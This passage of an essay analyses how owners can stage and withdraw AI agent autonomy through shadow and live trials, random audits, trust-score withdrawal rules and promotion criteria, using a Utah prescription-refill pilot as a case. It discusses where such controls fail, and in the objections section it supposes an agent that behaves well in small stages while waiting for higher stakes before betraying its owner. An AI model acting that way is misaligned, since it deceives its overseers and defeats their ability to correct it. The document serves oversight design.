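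A silent trial can't show what happens once people act on the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about hospitals, and it applies even more to an agent that takes several steps. If the agent drafts a reply to a customer but an employee sends a different one, the customer answers the employee, and the log has no record of how the agent would have handled an answer to its own draft. A silent trial also can't show how fraudsters would adapt to an agent, or how a trading agent's orders would move prices.

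The owner needs a limited live trial for that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends one only after shadow mode, once the risk is bounded. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says the owner should set the stopping criteria in advance. Without them, the owner may be tempted to explain away the first bad week.

### Changing one permission at a time

If an owner changes several things at once and failures rise, nobody can tell which change caused the rise. In the worked example at the start, the owner removed the reviewer and gave the agent harder work at the same time. Making one change at a time would have shown the effect of each, so the owner could have kept one and reversed the other.

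However, testing changes separately doesn't show their combined effect, so the combination needs its own trial. In that example, adding the two separate increases to the original failure rate gives a prediction of 1.45%, less than half of the true 3.35%, because the reviewer had also been stopping errors on the hard tasks. Permissions can also create a risk together that neither creates alone. An agent can leak confidential files by email only if it has seen the files and can send email.

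It also helps to leave some randomly chosen work under the old permissions. If failures rise there as well as under the new permissions, the cause is probably something other than the added autonomy, such as a busy season or a new kind of customer.

Keeping a separate record for each task and permission prevents success on easy work from counting as evidence that an agent can do hard work. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that lets an agent update dependencies (the outside code its product relies on) without supervision, but requires a human-approved plan for any change to the login system. After a quarter of trouble-free updates and two login changes that raised serious questions, the team revises the rule for updates and keeps the one for logins. A single success rate for both would mostly have measured the updates. But separate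 records are shorter, so the agent takes longer to earn each permission.

### Random audits

After removing the reviewer, the owner can still have someone check a random sample of the agent's actions. Otherwise, the record could look clean only because nobody is checking for mistakes.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, and a reviewer checks 200 of them at random and finds 3 failures. The estimated failure rate is 1.5%, or about 150 failures in all. Because the sample contains so few failures, the 95% interval is wide, running from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%, or about 30 to 430 failures.

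An owner who can tolerate a rate of 5% can probably carry on, but one who needs it to be below 2% can't conclude from this audit that it is. If the true rate is 1.5%, showing that it is below 2% would take roughly ten times as many checks. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so 200 checks would give nearly the same interval if the agent had taken a million actions. The owner of an agent that takes many actions can therefore get a useful estimate by checking a tiny share of them.

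The sample has to be random, but it can include a larger share of some kinds of action than others. Say 9,500 of the actions are routine and 500 are refunds. The reviewer checks 100 of each and finds 1 routine failure and 5 failed refunds. Weighting each failure rate by that kind's share of the actions gives an overall rate of 1.2%. Dividing 6 failures by 200 checks would give 3%, which is too high because refunds are half the sample but only 5% of the actions. The owner also learns that refunds fail about five times as often as routine actions, although that comparison is rough with so few failures.

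Auditors can miss failures, as reviewers do, and can also mark correct work as wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the disagreements came from the people's errors. The researchers recommend having someone settle each disagreement before counting it as an error by either side.

An audit is much better at measuring harm than preventing it. In this example, 9,800 actions took effect without anyone checking them. An owner who wants to stop failures should also review the actions that look riskiest, and keep those results out of the random sample.

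### Rules for withdrawing autonomy

An owner also needs a rule for taking autonomy back. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested one that withdraws autonomy faster than it grants it. It combines three measurements, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

$$g = 0.5\,(\text{trust}) + 0.3\,(\text{stability}) - 0.2\,(\text{risk}).$$

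Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of autonomy. The agent moves up one level after its score has been at least 0.05 above the next cut-off three times in a row. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the agent immediately drops to the level that matches its new score. Otherwise its level stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues ran this rule on 100 simulated histories, each with 100 intervals. Conditions got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. For comparison, they ran a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move in either direction, and a fixed level that never changes. They then repeated the test with the same decline spread over more intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 bad intervals an agent spent, on average, with more autonomy than its score supported:

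| Decline spread over | Fast-withdrawal rule | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was sudden, the fast-withdrawal rule cut autonomy immediately in every history. It also started restoring autonomy sooner after conditions improved, taking 10.7 intervals on average instead of 17.1. But when the decline took 10 or 20 intervals, the rule never cut autonomy and did slightly worse than keeping the level of autonomy fixed.

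The rule fails because it checks the size of each drop but not the score itself. An agent whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.25 in five steps of 0.09 keeps level 4, although its final score supports only level 1. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger for low scores but haven't tested one. An owner would want one because an agent's failure rate may climb slowly as people give it harder work or stop checking what it does.

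These were simulations without an AI agent. The levels granted no actual permissions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs without tuning them to real data. The simulation also supplied the trust score at every interval, whereas a real owner would have to estimate it from records that may get worse as supervision declines.

The withdrawal also has to apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and then queued. If the owner lowers the agent's limits while the order is waiting, a system that checks only for approval will still place it. Shajari proposes labeling each approval with the current version number of the agent's authority, which changes whenever that authority does. The last gateway before the market would then reject orders with old numbers.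 Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

### What counts as validation?

Proposals to relax oversight as an agent proves itself are now common, but some are vague about how it should do so. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes adjusting oversight based on "validated operational behavior" but doesn't define how to validate it.

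Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, are much more specific. Their agent holds a separate level for each skill and can't promote itself. To move up, it needs a person's authorisation and a record that meets these conditions:

- People corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier.
- That share is below a fixed threshold.
- If a validated automatic scorer is available, enough of the outputs pass it.

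So the main evidence of competence is that people correct the agent less. If a reviewer gets tired and corrections fall from 20% to 5%, the agent can meet the first two conditions without improving. An agent that never needed correcting can't meet the first condition, because its correction rate can't go below zero.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean reviewers are careless, and they recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. But their formula for promotion doesn't require the agent's reviewers to pass such a test. The agent can lose a level automatically when corrections rise, but at the highest level people step in only for exceptions, so corrections may stay low even if the agent does badly. A second trigger, for unfamiliar inputs, would catch some of those cases. Adding a random audit would provide correction data for the demotion rule. Their pilot tested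 ways to restore output quality, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as the judge. It didn't test whether promoted agents go on to do well.

The same doubt applies to Utah's first results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

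### Objections to staging

**Small stages may miss rare disasters.** An agent that causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions, on average, has an 85% chance of completing its first 16,000 without one. The bootstrapping rule would then let an owner with 90% prior confidence permit another 48,000 actions, during which the agent has a 38% chance of causing a disaster.

Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method is meant to limit the chance of a mishap in the next stage, not to find every fault. The 5% limit holds here because the owner thinks that most agents like this one have no such fault. But if the owner should have been only 50% sure that this one had none, the same stage could carry a risk of up to 30%, and the owner couldn't detect the mistake from the clean record. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much prior confidence that a complex self-driving car is fault-free, and they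 use the method only for the car's early operation. Confidence that a general-purpose AI agent is fault-free is probably no easier to justify.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, argues that basing expansion on mishap-free testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead. The owner would then have to examine possible causes of disaster before any occur. But a safety case can also omit a hazard nobody thought of, as Knight Capital's review of its controls did.

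An agent waiting for higher stakes before it betrays the owner would pass the small stages too, unless the owner raised the stakes by only a few percent a round, as in Hua and Watson's model. Bootstrapping, by contrast, can allow the next stage to be three times as large as everything before it. If more work also gives the agent more to gain from betrayal, autonomy would widen at very different speeds under the two methods.

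**Nobody can safely try an irreversible action.** Owners can often make the action reversible for a while, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding payments overnight. They can also try it first on a copy of the system. These precautions help only if someone finds the error in time, and Poursoltan and colleagues suggest measuring whether people do when they review an AI system's actions afterwards. Some actions can't be delayed or tested realistically on a copy. An agent can't take back a secret it has published, and a test mailbox won't show what a real recipient would do with it. The owner may have to require human approval for such actions permanently, whatever the agent's record on other work. Poursoltan and colleagues similarly think human review may remain the right arrangement in hospitals in the long term.

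**The agent may change between stages.** The bootstrapping calculation assumes that it doesn't. Bishop and colleagues reply that the old record still helps if the owner can show that an update made the system no less safe, because the record can then only understate the system's safety. This is hard to show for a language model. *Soei* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests and automatically lowering a coding agent's autonomy if the results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. Such tests catch known problems that return but can miss new ones.

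Keeping one version of the agent for a whole stage avoids the difficulty if the stage is short. But if an agent takes 1,000 relevant actions a month and is updated monthly, no version will finish a stage that needs 3,000. The owner also has to freeze more than the model. Shajari points out that some agents now rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills as they work, and argues that they shouldn't automatically keep their old authority after such changes.

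**Widening autonomy slowly can also harm people.** Patients who can't get a timely refill go without their medicine, and someone who misses doses of a blood-pressure drug faces a higher risk of stroke, according to a comment quoted by Medical Economics (2026). Staging can be fast when the evidence arrives quickly. If each stage allows three times as many actions as the record so far, an agent with 100 clean actions can pass 100,000 after five more stages. But the harm from a bad renewal might take months to appear, and starting the next stage before then would give the agent more autonomy before the results of the last stage are known.

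Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to continue phase one, but it doesn't support moving to phase two. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing all renewals and that Doctronic expected to automate them fully soon.

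After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Without those measurements, nobody could say how many missed doses another month of phase one would lead to. The state could have started counting missed doses in phase one.
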